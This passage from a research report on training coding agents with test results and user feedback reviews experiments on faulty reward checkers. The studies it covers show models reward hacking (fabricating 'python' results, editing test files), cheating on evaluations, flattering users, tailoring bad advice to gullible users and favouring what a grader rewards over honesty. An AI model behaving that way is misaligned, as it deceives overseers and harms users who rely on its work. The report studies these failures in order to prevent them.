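Repeated errors don't always do much damage, however. In Zhang's MBPP runs, the weak tests raised the reward during training by about eight points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. Rejecting correct mathematics answers did more harm in the *TinyV* experiments, where accuracy reached 51.82% with these false negatives and 54.46% when the researchers corrected them.

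Errors by model judges can do more harm than their frequency suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A judge that made random errors 19% of the time would have a $J$ of about 0.6, which should have been more than enough for learning.

Individual users' errors are closer to random in that differences in mood and in how easily people are pleased average out over many sessions. A reward model does this averaging when it learns from ratings. If it could recognise good work perfectly, it would score good work at 0.70 and bad work at 0.40 under the invented rates, so it would always rank good work above bad. Developers would still have to collect enough ratings to train it, and the biases that users share would remain.

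## Errors the agent can learn to exploit

Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys did lasting damage because each one rewarded the same wrong answer every time, but each key affected only one question. An error tied to something the agent can include in any attempt, such as a phrase, a style of answer or, for Composer, a clarifying question, can affect every task. How often the error occurs also changes during training, because each update changes how often the agent produces that feature.

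In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of this kind in an otherwise perfect checker. Some of the most damaging errors were among the rarest at the start.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic checker

The tasks were sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate and grade any number of these, so the researchers always knew which rewards were wrong. They trained two models, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and an OLMo model with seven billion, for 500 updates, each using 64 new sums with four attempts per sum. Before training, the models solved about one sum in five.

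Egashira and colleagues sorted the training runs into four types. In an ideal run, the checker makes almost no errors. A delayed run lags behind the ideal run but ends near the same accuracy. In a plateau, accuracy rises but stops well below that of the ideal run. In a collapse, accuracy falls, sometimes to almost zero. The table gives accuracy on 500 new sums after training.

| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
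|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delayed |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delayed |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delayed |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
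| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

The systematic false negatives did little harm. When the checker rejected correct answers with the formatting mark, the models learned to leave the mark out and finished within half a point of the ideal run. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all correct answers were in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved, though later than usual. An agent can't always avoid an error like this. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the agent gets no useful signal for learning that subject.

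Some of the runs with random errors did worse than "delayed" suggests. With half of its correct answers rejected, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind the ideal run when the experiment ended.

The systematic false positives were much worse. When the checker accepted answers within 10% of the right one, the models learned to get close, and by about update 50 nearly every attempt earned the reward. Attempts at the same sum then all scored 1, which left the models hardly anything to learn from.

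### Why "Certainly" stalled training and "python" ruined it

The models adopted the style of answer that goes with the rewarded word, rather than just adding the word to their usual answers. They mostly worked through the sum correctly after "Certainly", but when the word was "python", they wrote code they couldn't run and then made up a result.

A short calculation shows why the two words had such different effects. Suppose an ordinary attempt is correct with probability $a$ and an attempt containing the word is correct with probability $c$. The checker accepts a wrong answer containing the word with probability $q$. The average rewards are

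$$\text{without the word: } a, \qquad \text{with the word: } c+(1-c)\,q$$

In the main experiments $q$ was 1, so every attempt with the word earned the full reward. At the start, an ordinary attempt earned about 0.2 on average, so training strongly favoured the word. Once nearly every attempt contains it, correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn $q$, so the gap between them (Youden's index $J$) is $1-q$, which is zero here. Rad and colleagues predict no further learning at that point, and accuracy stays near whatever the new style allows. That accuracy was moderate for "Certainly" and close to zero for "python".

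The checker's errors did less damage when Egashira and colleagues made them less reliable. With $q$ at 0.8, the "python" error greatly delayed training but no longer caused a full collapse, and the Qwen model began to recover after about 100 updates. With $q$ at 0.5, the models didn't exploit the error at all. This fits the calculation, since a style that is almost never correct earns a reward of about $q$, and so has no advantage once ordinary attempts succeed more often than that. By the same reasoning, a shortcut has its biggest advantage on tasks the agent usually fails.

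To predict which errors cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured two things before training. One is how often the model already uses the rewarded phrase. The other is the phrase's conditional advantage:

$$C=\frac{A^*_1+A^*_2+\dots+A^*_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts that contain the phrase, and $A^*_1$ to $A^*_n$ are the advantages that those attempts would have had with a perfect checker. A positive value means that attempts with the phrase tend to be better than average. The researchers used phrases of three words, which are tied to a particular behaviour more closely than single words like "Certainly" are. They trained a separate OLMo model for each of about 60 phrases. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

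| Rewarded phrase | Attempts containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase's starting frequency decided the outcome only when the conditional advantage was negative, so the two measurements don't multiply into a single score. With a positive advantage, training reached a plateau whether the phrase was common or rare, because correct answers helped to spread it. With a negative advantage, the common phrase took over, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. The rare phrase died out, presumably because ordinary answers became accurate before it could spread.

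A checker with a low error rate before training can therefore still produce a bad model. In another test, the checker accepted answers that were too high or too low by up to a set amount. Accepting errors in only one direction made the checker strictly more accurate, but the trained models were worse, especially OLMo. The effect of an error also depended on the model being trained. The error that had ruined two other models had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model, because that model never wrote "python".

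When a perfect checker was used for one update in ten, most errors that had stopped improvement only delayed it. The models kept using the rewarded phrase but learned to combine it with correct working. Preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect checker on every second update, which would remove much of the saving from using an imperfect one.

The researchers planted these errors, and both the errors and the task were simple, although a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern. Real test suites have many different gaps, and it isn't obvious that an agent can find one feature that lets it exploit them all.

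### A weak test suite that did little harm

Zhang tested this with MBPP's original tests in a preregistered experiment, setting the main question and the standard for judging the answer before collecting the results. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 exercises for 400 updates, five times with rewards from the original tests and five times with rewards from the extended tests. Zhang then used extended tests to score both sets of models on 292 exercises they hadn't trained on.

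The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. On the new exercises, the models trained with the extended tests were only 0.2 points ahead (90% confidence interval −0.4 to 0.7). Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points from training with the weak tests, and the whole interval is well below that limit.

The standard was lenient, however, because training with either reward improved accuracy on new exercises by only 1.6 to 2.9 points. A loss of 1.5 points would have cancelled more than half of that gain. Even a loss of 0.7 points, which the experiment can't rule out, would cancel about a quarter of it or more.

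The models also showed no sign of learning to exploit the tests. The share of rewards going to programs that failed the extended tests stayed at about 15% throughout. Zhang sampled from three untrained models and found that they already produced the typical wrong outputs that the weak tests accepted. In the exercise with the most such outputs, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different from one another. Training apparently selected mistakes that the models already made rather than teaching them new ones.

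There was also no growth in runs of 800 updates with two other models. The evidence is fairly strong for one of them, but the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points in the other.

An error probably has to recur across tasks, in a form the agent can learn, before the agent can exploit it on a large scale. The word "Certainly" earned a reward on every sum, whereas a gap in one exercise's tests does not help the agent on the next exercise. The wrong programs that passed had no obvious feature in common, so reinforcing one of them would teach the model little that it could use elsewhere.

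Zhang's check of the untrained model's solutions also predicted where the weak tests would fail. On the 77 training exercises where at least one of those solutions passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, 45.9% of the rewards in training went to programs that failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the other exercises. About half of all such rewards came from 18 test suites, so developers could remove much of the problem by repairing a small number of suites.

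### Stronger tests for a coding agent

Liu and colleagues, the Arctic-SWE team, found that weak tests mattered more for a coding agent. They collected 21,099 bug-fixing tasks from three public datasets, and 17,861 passed the usual check against the old code and the reference fix. For each of those, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote wrong patches that a programmer might produce from the issue alone, and ran the tests on them. On 5,351 tasks, or 30%, a wrong patch earned the full reward.

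One of these tasks came from amaranth, a hardware design library. Python 3.11 had renamed a class from `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`, and the issue asked the project to do the same. The wrong patch left the class as it was and added one line that made the new name point to it. It passed all 20 tests because they checked only that the name `EnumType` could be imported.

That is a mild example, since code using the new name would still work. A task from the image library Pillow is more worrying. The issue was about inverting black-and-white images, but the only test that determined the reward called the function without checking what it returned, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed.

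The model also looked for the opposite error by writing correct patches that differed from the reference fix. It classified the tests as too restrictive on 3,143 tasks, or 17.6%. All these counts depend on the model's classification of patches as correct or wrong. They could be too high, but they could also be too low, because failing to find a wrong patch that passes doesn't prove that none exists.

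The best evidence about training comes from an experiment that repaired weak tests. The Qwen model strengthened the tests that had accepted wrong patches, and each new requirement had to follow from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour. Liu and colleagues then trained a four-billion-parameter agent twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

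The agent trained on stronger tests did better on SWE-bench Verified at every matching checkpoint. After 200 updates it scored 59.1%, while the other agent's best score in 350 updates was 55.5%. In the team's other comparison, a filtered set of 7,500 tasks beat an unfiltered set by 1.3 to 7.5 points, according to Snowflake, the company behind the project. That comparison is weaker evidence because the unfiltered set also contained tests that rejected good patches, so we can't tell from it how much harm the false positives did.

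The training software retired a task once an agent had solved it in all eight attempts. By update 250, it had retired 40.9% of tasks for the agent trained with the original tests and 29.0% for the agent trained with the stronger ones. Snowflake calls the difference "mastery that was never real". The paper makes a more cautious claim, because the two agents had learned from different rewards and were no longer producing the same patches.

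Some of the damage may also have come from losing useful tasks too early rather than from learning bad habits. With the original tests, the software could retire a task that the agent had only appeared to solve, so the agent could no longer learn from it. The team repeated few of its comparisons, so the exact size of the advantage is also uncertain.

### Why the two results differ

The proportion of weak tests probably matters a great deal. Every task in the Arctic-SWE comparison had tests that accepted a known wrong patch, whereas Zhang found weak tests on only 77 of the 250 training exercises. Zhang's models also improved by at most three points, which left little room for a difference between the two rewards. The Arctic-SWE agent started from 47.4% and gained about 12 points with the stronger tests.

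The replacement tests also differed in quality. Only about half of the programs that the extended MBPP tests rejected were verifiably wrong, so Zhang's stronger reward removed some false positives but also withheld credit from acceptable programs. Liu and colleagues told their model not to test private details of the reference fix, which should have limited this problem, but they didn't measure how often the new tests rejected good patches.

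Task length and model size may also help explain the difference. An MBPP solution is one short function, while the coding agent could take up to 100 turns in a large project, so it had many more opportunities to fix the reported case and miss the general one. The agent was also roughly three to four times the size of Zhang's models, and a more capable model may find more ways to pass a weak test. The number of updates can't explain the difference, because Zhang trained for slightly longer.

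How the researchers found wrong solutions affects the error rates more than it affects the training results. Zhang counted mistakes that small models made on their own. Liu and colleagues used a much larger model that had seen the reference fix and was looking for weaknesses, so a task could count as weak even if the agent in training would never write the patch that exposed it. For this reason, 30% is a poor estimate of how often the tests rewarded bad work. The search method can't explain why stronger tests helped more, because tasks whose gaps the agent never found would have reduced the benefit of strengthening the tests.

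No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Until one does, the MBPP result offers little reassurance to developers of coding agents, because their agents' tasks are much closer to those in Arctic-SWE.

### From passing tests to pleasing the grader

The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts. Agents also learn to obtain answers instead of working them out. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every frontier model tested tried this on unseen problems, mostly the hardest ones.

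Learning to cheat on some tasks may also change how an agent behaves on others. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a November 2025 report by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as showing that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. One explanation is that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task. Developers can partly prevent misaligned behaviour from spreading by telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that the rewarded behaviour is also what they asked for.

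This finding may not apply to every false positive. Zhang points out that wrong programs that pass weak tests by accident don't carry the meaning of cheating, which seems to drive the wider misbehaviour. Rewarding a model for these programs may teach it only to repeat the same errors.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether training makes a model give more weight to what the grader rewards. This is hard to observe directly because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers.

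To separate what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership wants, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers didn't put these preferences in the prompt because the model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

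| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Even without any invented documents, it broke the promise close to 87% of the time. The grader's influence also rose during training across 14 coding evaluations on harmless style choices, such as the type of quotation marks. The influence of users relative to leadership changed little. The size of the trend varied between evaluations. The versions tested came from a training run without safety training and are not the o3 that OpenAI released.

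The researchers also measured this effect in versions of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, that others had trained to reward hack by cheating on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results make the MBPP experiment less reassuring. Zhang's small models had no single feature that would exploit every weak test. A model that can work out what a grader will accept may not need one, because it can look for a weakness in how each task is graded. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this directly, but if it's true, varied errors would protect less against exploitation as agents improve.

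Current agents cheat, but how often varies widely by model and test. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, published cheating rates across 25 scenarios in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 was again among the best models but cheated 11% of the time, and the next model cheated 39% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

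TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that models often learn this habit in training and that the target rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. Even low rates add up. Over 20 independent opportunities, an agent that cheats at a rate of 0.8% has a 15% chance of cheating at least once, and an agent that cheats at a rate of 4.1% has a 57% chance.

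These rates don't show which rewards taught the models to cheat, or whether errors in the rewards were responsible. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also tests models for cheating, says that training techniques substantially shape the behaviour and that capability alone doesn't explain it, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models about it afterwards is an unreliable check. In AISI's tests, they didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

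### Users whose errors the agent can recognise

User feedback can also contain systematic errors, because an agent that works with people gets information about the user as part of its task. When a user rewards bad advice, the reward is a systematic false positive if the agent can recognize such users from the conversation or the user's history.

Suppose 98% of users judge an agent's advice perfectly and 2% judge it backwards. $J$ is a nearly perfect 0.96 averaged over all users, but −1 among the 2%. An agent that can't tell the two groups apart will learn to give everyone good advice, but one that can will get more reward by giving the 2% bad advice. The simulated chatbot of Williams, Carroll and colleagues learned to do this.

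An agent trained on user feedback can learn habits that please most users, such as flattery, whether or not its answers are correct. GPT-4o became more flattering after OpenAI added user ratings to its reward. A flattering agent can still be useful, but flattery can raise its reward enough that correctness counts for less.

Noisy ratings also make shortcuts more rewarding relative to good work. In the invented example from the previous section, 95% of good attempts pass the tests, but only 70% get a thumbs-up from users. A shortcut that gets a thumbs-up 75% of the time would therefore earn more reward on average than work that is always good, while one that passes the tests 75% of the time would earn less.

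Reward models can also turn a weak bias that users share into a consistent one. If flattering answers get a thumbs-up 52% of the time and equally good plain answers 50%, a reward model that has learned the difference will rank the flattering answer higher every time. When attempts differ in nothing else, GRPO gives this two-point preference as large an advantage as it would give a much stronger one.

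Developers can look for weak tests by running a stronger set on the same programs, but they have no equivalent check for user ratings. Another person could review a sample of highly rated sessions, but they would need to know how the advice turned out, and the most susceptible users may never report bad results.

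## Cost, delay and ways to combine the two signals

Developers pay for tests when they build the environments, and again for the computing time each attempt uses. With user feedback, the attempts cost little extra because a company with a live product is already serving those requests. Its main expenses are running the product, attracting enough users and turning their reactions into rewards.

### What tests cost

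*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of building environments in unusual detail. For each of about 572,000 pull requests to Python projects, AI agents tried to build a working copy of the project and a script to run the relevant tests. Sixty-four machines produced 45,320 working environments in about two weeks for $891,000, or about $20 per environment.

Many of the tasks turned out to be trivial or impossible. Fu and colleagues spent another $576,000 having a model attempt them, and kept about 9,000. The whole project cost about $163 for each environment kept. That includes collecting 13,000 successful attempts as training examples, so the environments alone would have cost somewhat less.

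Attempts to build environments automatically often fail. On 54 scientific software projects, *EnvAgent* (2026) produced 36 to 49 working environments, depending on the model, while the methods it was compared with produced 20 to 28. Environments also take up a lot of storage. In *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026), the average environment took up 1 to 4 gigabytes, depending on the build method. At that size, 45,320 environments would fill 45 to 190 terabytes, although many share components that need storing only once. *SWE-World* (2026) avoids this overhead by training models to predict what commands and tests would output, but wrong predictions cause errors in the reward.

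AI companies also buy environments. The prices for bought tasks and replicas in this table come from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this industry for the research group Epoch AI.

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Automatically built coding environment | $20 |
| The same, per environment kept after filtering | $163 |
| One task from a specialist company | $200–2,000 |
| Replica of a website for agents to practise on | $20,000 |
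| High-quality replica of a product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| Computing for 64 long attempts at one task | $480 |

A single replica can support hundreds of tasks. The computing figure comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), which assumes 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens, or $7.50 per attempt. At 64 attempts, a task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if developers reuse it in five runs. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu sell environments, so they have an interest in making expensive ones look worthwhile. The total also depends heavily on the number of attempts. With 16 per task, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, one run would cost $120. The assumed length is realistic for agents. According to AI Engineer's notes on a 2025 conference talk, Composer's training attempts used hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens.

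Even at $120 a run, computing can cost more than building the environment. Saving money on the tests is then a mistake, because a $20 task whose tests reject correct fixes wastes everything spent on attempting it. Quality control also limits the supply of tasks, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named it as the main obstacle to producing more.

### What user feedback costs, and when it arrives

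To train on live sessions, a company needs software in its product that records what users do, a system that turns those records into rewards, and a way to release new versions quickly. It also needs heavy traffic. Jackson and colleagues say that the reward is noisy even with fresh data from the current model, and that training needs large batches to make progress. A company with a few hundred users could run a test suite as well as Cursor can, but it would have too little traffic to copy Cursor's live training.

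Test results normally arrive within minutes of the agent finishing. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect that to change as agents take on longer jobs in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result. It will also come later, so if an agent works for eight hours and Cursor releases a new version every five, the feedback will be about a model that Cursor has already replaced.

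Companies can limit the risk to users by starting with a small group. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to this kind of training, suggests testing it first on users who opt in to experiments with new models. Companies still need to ask these users separately whether their code may become training data, because agreeing to try a new model doesn't cover that.

Defending against abuse is harder. The attack that Hillel and colleagues demonstrated used only prompts and votes, so restricting access to the training system wouldn't stop it. Developers would have to check the votes themselves and, for example, limit how much one account can influence an update.

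### Adding the scores together

The simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted sum. Suppose answer A scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.3 for approval, while answer B scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights $w_c$ for correctness and $w_a$ for approval, the rewards are

$$\text{A: } w_c+0.3\,w_a \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.6\,w_c+0.9\,w_a$$

B scores higher than A when $0.6\,w_a$ is greater than $0.4\,w_c$, that is, when the weight on approval is more than two-thirds of the weight on correctness. With equal weights, B scores 1.5 and A scores 1.3, even though B is the less correct answer. If approval has half the weight of correctness, A scores higher, by 1.15 to 1.05.

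If A and B are the only attempts in the group, GRPO gives the higher-scoring one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whatever the margin. Raising approval's weight therefore doesn't change the update from this pair until the weight passes two-thirds, when the update reverses.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out a related problem. When two attempts are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards and one attempt earns neither, GRPO gives the other attempt the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them, so an attempt that earns both gets twice the advantage of one that earns a single reward. In five training runs on tool calling, a small Qwen model reached higher scores for both correctness and format with GDPO than with GRPO.

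Separate normalisation also changes what the weights mean. In the example, A would get +1 for correctness and −1 for approval, and B would get the reverse, so B would win only if approval had the larger weight. But a tiny difference in approval would count as much as a large difference in correctness, which is a problem if the approval scores are noisy.

No choice of weights is entirely safe. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to raise than another, the model often concentrates on the easier one regardless of the weights. User approval can be easier to raise because writing a friendlier closing message takes less skill than making a correct fix. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye even though the reward for predicted heart reactions had a smaller weight than the reward for helpfulness.

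### Requiring correctness first

A gate prevents this trade by counting approval only when an answer is correct enough:

$$R=\begin{cases} r_c+w\,r_a & \text{if } r_c\ge t\\ r_c & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_c$ is the correctness score, $r_a$ is the approval score, $w$ is approval's weight and $t$ is the threshold. With a threshold of 1, answer B earns 0.6 however much users like it, and A always scores higher. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, gating the easier reward improved the priority objective more than giving that objective a larger weight. *VeriGate* (2026) also found that a gated design worked better than adding the outcome reward to the score for every step.

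In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiplied the two signals instead, though their second signal was likeness to human work, not user approval. They trained a discriminator model to distinguish human answers from the agent's. A correct answer's reward was the discriminator's estimated probability that a person had written it, and a wrong answer's reward was 0. On short bug-fixing tasks, training on tests alone taught the model to rewrite whole programs, against its instructions. With the combined reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed about as small as human ones.

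Another of their experiments used a checker that the model could cheat by editing the test file. Among models that first imitated examples and then trained on the checker's reward, the cheating rate exceeded 96%, even with a penalty for drifting. With the combined reward it was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating began to spread around update 30 but then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. Adding the two signals worked much worse here than multiplying them, because a cheating answer could still earn the checker's reward. On the bug-fixing tasks, it made little difference whether the signals were added or multiplied.

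The gate in that experiment was faulty, and the second signal made up for it. User approval could do the same only for faults that users notice. In the earlier example of the shop's order software, both fixes pass every test, so both get through the gate. Users then prefer the fix that shows a friendly message but leaves refunds broken. A gate stops user approval from outweighing a failed test, but it doesn't catch faults that the tests miss. When the tests wrongly reject a good fix, the gate also discards users' approval of it.

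Some developers avoid the trade-off between the two signals by using them for different tasks. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes using answer checks where a correct answer exists and preference models for open-ended requests. Separating tasks this way is harder for a coding agent, because a single request usually involves both correctness and taste.

### Using feedback outside the reward

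Predicted user reactions can also rank finished attempts, as in CharacterFlywheel. Training software for a coding agent could discard the patches that fail the tests, then train the agent to imitate the highest-ranked patch that remains.

Complaints are more useful still when developers turn them into tests. Suppose a customer of the shop complains at the end of the month that a refund was too low. Used directly as a reward, the complaint would come weeks late and count against only one attempt, but a test that calculates the refund can check every future attempt at similar work. Barber and Denain note that companies such as Cursor can use their user data to build training tasks.

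The new test, like any other, needs to be checked against the broken code and against different correct fixes. A complaint about something no test can measure, such as an agent changing files nobody mentioned, can become a line in a rubric, a written list of criteria for a reviewer or model to apply. Either way, someone has to decide whether the user was right. This takes more work than recording a thumbs-down, but it keeps many mistaken complaints out of the reward.

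### OpenClaw-RL

Wang and colleagues built OpenClaw-RL to learn from both tools and users in one system. It works with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and with other agents, including coding agents. After each action, a judge model reads the next message, which may be a user's reply or a tool's output, and votes +1 if the action was good, −1 if it was bad or 0 if it was neutral. A passing test or a reply like "that worked" counts as good, and an error message or a repeated request counts as bad. The judge can vote several times, and the system then uses the majority vote. Because a live user sees only one reply, the system uses the vote itself as the advantage.

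When the judge finds a useful correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", it also writes a short hint to preserve the content. The software adds the hint to the original prompt, and a copy of the model recalculates the probability of each token in the reply it had already written. In the simplest version, the advantage of token $y_i$ is

$$A_i=\log \pi(y_i\mid s,h,y_{<i})-\log \pi(y_i\mid s,y_{<i})$$

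where $s$ is the prompt, $h$ is the hint and $y_{<i}$ is the reply up to that point. Suppose the hint is to avoid bold text. If the symbol that starts bold text had a probability of 0.6 without the hint and 0.06 with it, its advantage is −2.3, and training makes it less likely. A plain word that rises from 0.2 to 0.4 gets +0.69. The correction thus changes specific parts of the reply, while a vote pushes every token the same way.

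The full version compares the model's four most probable tokens at each position, not just the one it wrote. For personal assistants, it limits each difference to between −1 and +1. The judge writes three hints, and the software uses the one that changes the model's likely tokens least, because large changes make training unstable. Votes and hints have equal weight in the update.

To test this, Wang and colleagues used a language model to play three users with schoolwork to do. A student wanted answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows the average number of sessions before the agent's first reply met the user's preference three times in a row.

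| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory tool | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory tool | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining votes and hints clearly worked better than using either alone. For a single user, though, the combination was no faster than a memory tool, which stores information about the user without changing the model's weights. Memory tools lengthen every prompt, but the training system used eight GPUs to serve and train a model with only four billion parameters.

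The preferences were also easy to satisfy. Phrases such as "well done!" met the teacher's preference, and at least 100 tokens of grading met the teaching assistant's. The measure did not cover whether the mathematics was correct, so the experiment shows that an agent can quickly learn a user's style, but not that it becomes more useful.

For agents with a checkable task, OpenClaw-RL adds the outcome to the average vote on each step, then compares steps at the same point in different attempts. This raised the score from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent solving mathematics problems with tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for one operating a graphical interface. The second result is weaker evidence because it comes from the agent's training tasks. Weighting the two signals equally is risky. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a good step in a failed attempt earns more (1) than a bad step in a successful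 one (0).

None of these experiments combined an independent test of success with a user's reaction to the same work. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections could poison the model, and that a model trained on one person's sessions may contain private information that attackers could seek.

### Training for success and satisfaction together

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined the two signals in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, using simulated users. They made precise bug reports vague, and the agent had to find which functions in the project needed changing. It could ask the user questions. Its reward was the sum of one score for the task, one for how much effort its questions demanded of the user, and one for following the user's preferences, such as wanting all questions at the start.

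| Training reward | Task score | Low-effort sessions | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Training on the task alone made the agent worse at following preferences. Adding the user rewards reversed that and lowered the task score by only half a point. The sum worked partly because it was close to a gate, where user rewards count only if the task succeeds. Good behavior toward the user could add at most 0.1 to the reward for a failed attempt, while each question that required serious work from the user subtracted 0.5. The software also limited the total to between 0 and 1, so two such questions could remove nearly all the reward for a success.

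*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gave the outcome more weight than a judge's scores for individual turns. The customer-service agent earned 10 points if it made the right changes to a shop's database, and the judge's scores could add or subtract at most 5, so a failed attempt could never outscore a successful one. The agent's success rate was 51.3% when it was trained on the outcome alone and 53.9% when the judge's scores were added. The simulated customer replied to the agent but did not rate it, so the experiment tested the use of feedback on the conversation rather than on customer satisfaction.

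Simulated users make group comparison possible, because the same user and request can be repeated many times. But an agent may learn habits that suit only the simulation. *MIMESIS* (2026) found that ordinary language models playing users can substantially distort how difficult a conversation is. It trained a nine-billion-parameter model on human conversations to play users more realistically. Agents trained with this model did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested on nine other simulated users.

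Making simulated users less helpful isn't enough by itself to prepare agents for uncommunicative users. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), agents trained on user messages with information removed handled such users no better than agents trained with communicative ones. The agents needed the missing information to earn the reward, so practice could not replace it.

The best test is with real people. Sun and colleagues ran such a test and report that their agents improved users' satisfaction on coding tasks. Most other results in this area come from simulated users or automatic scoring. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), for example, measures "satisfaction" as the share of objective requirements on a checklist that an answer meets.

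### Catching a bad mixture

A combined reward can rise while the agent's work gets worse. If training with equal weights moves an agent from answers like A to answers like B, its average reward rises from 1.3 to 1.5 while correctness falls from 1.0 to 0.6. Developers who plot only the total will see steady improvement, whereas plotting the two scores separately shows approval rising as correctness falls. It also helps to track behaviour that neither score covers, such as how often the agent edits files. Cursor noticed this way that Composer was asking questions to avoid risky edits.

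Separate plots can't reveal a fault in the tests themselves, so developers also need held-out tests that the reward never uses. Damani and colleagues measured cheating as the difference between the model's score on a test file it could edit and its score on a protected copy. In ordinary projects, the held-out tests should also cover different behaviour, such as refunds in the shop example, because a copy of the same tests would have the same gaps. If developers repeatedly use the held-out tests to choose which version of the agent to keep, the agent can gradually fit those tests too.

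Expert reviewers can find faults that nobody wrote a test for. They should see a random sample of attempts, including ones that scored well on both signals, and have more than the ten minutes per program that Wen and colleagues allowed. Developers also need to decide beforehand which findings would stop a release. OpenAI, for example, launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.
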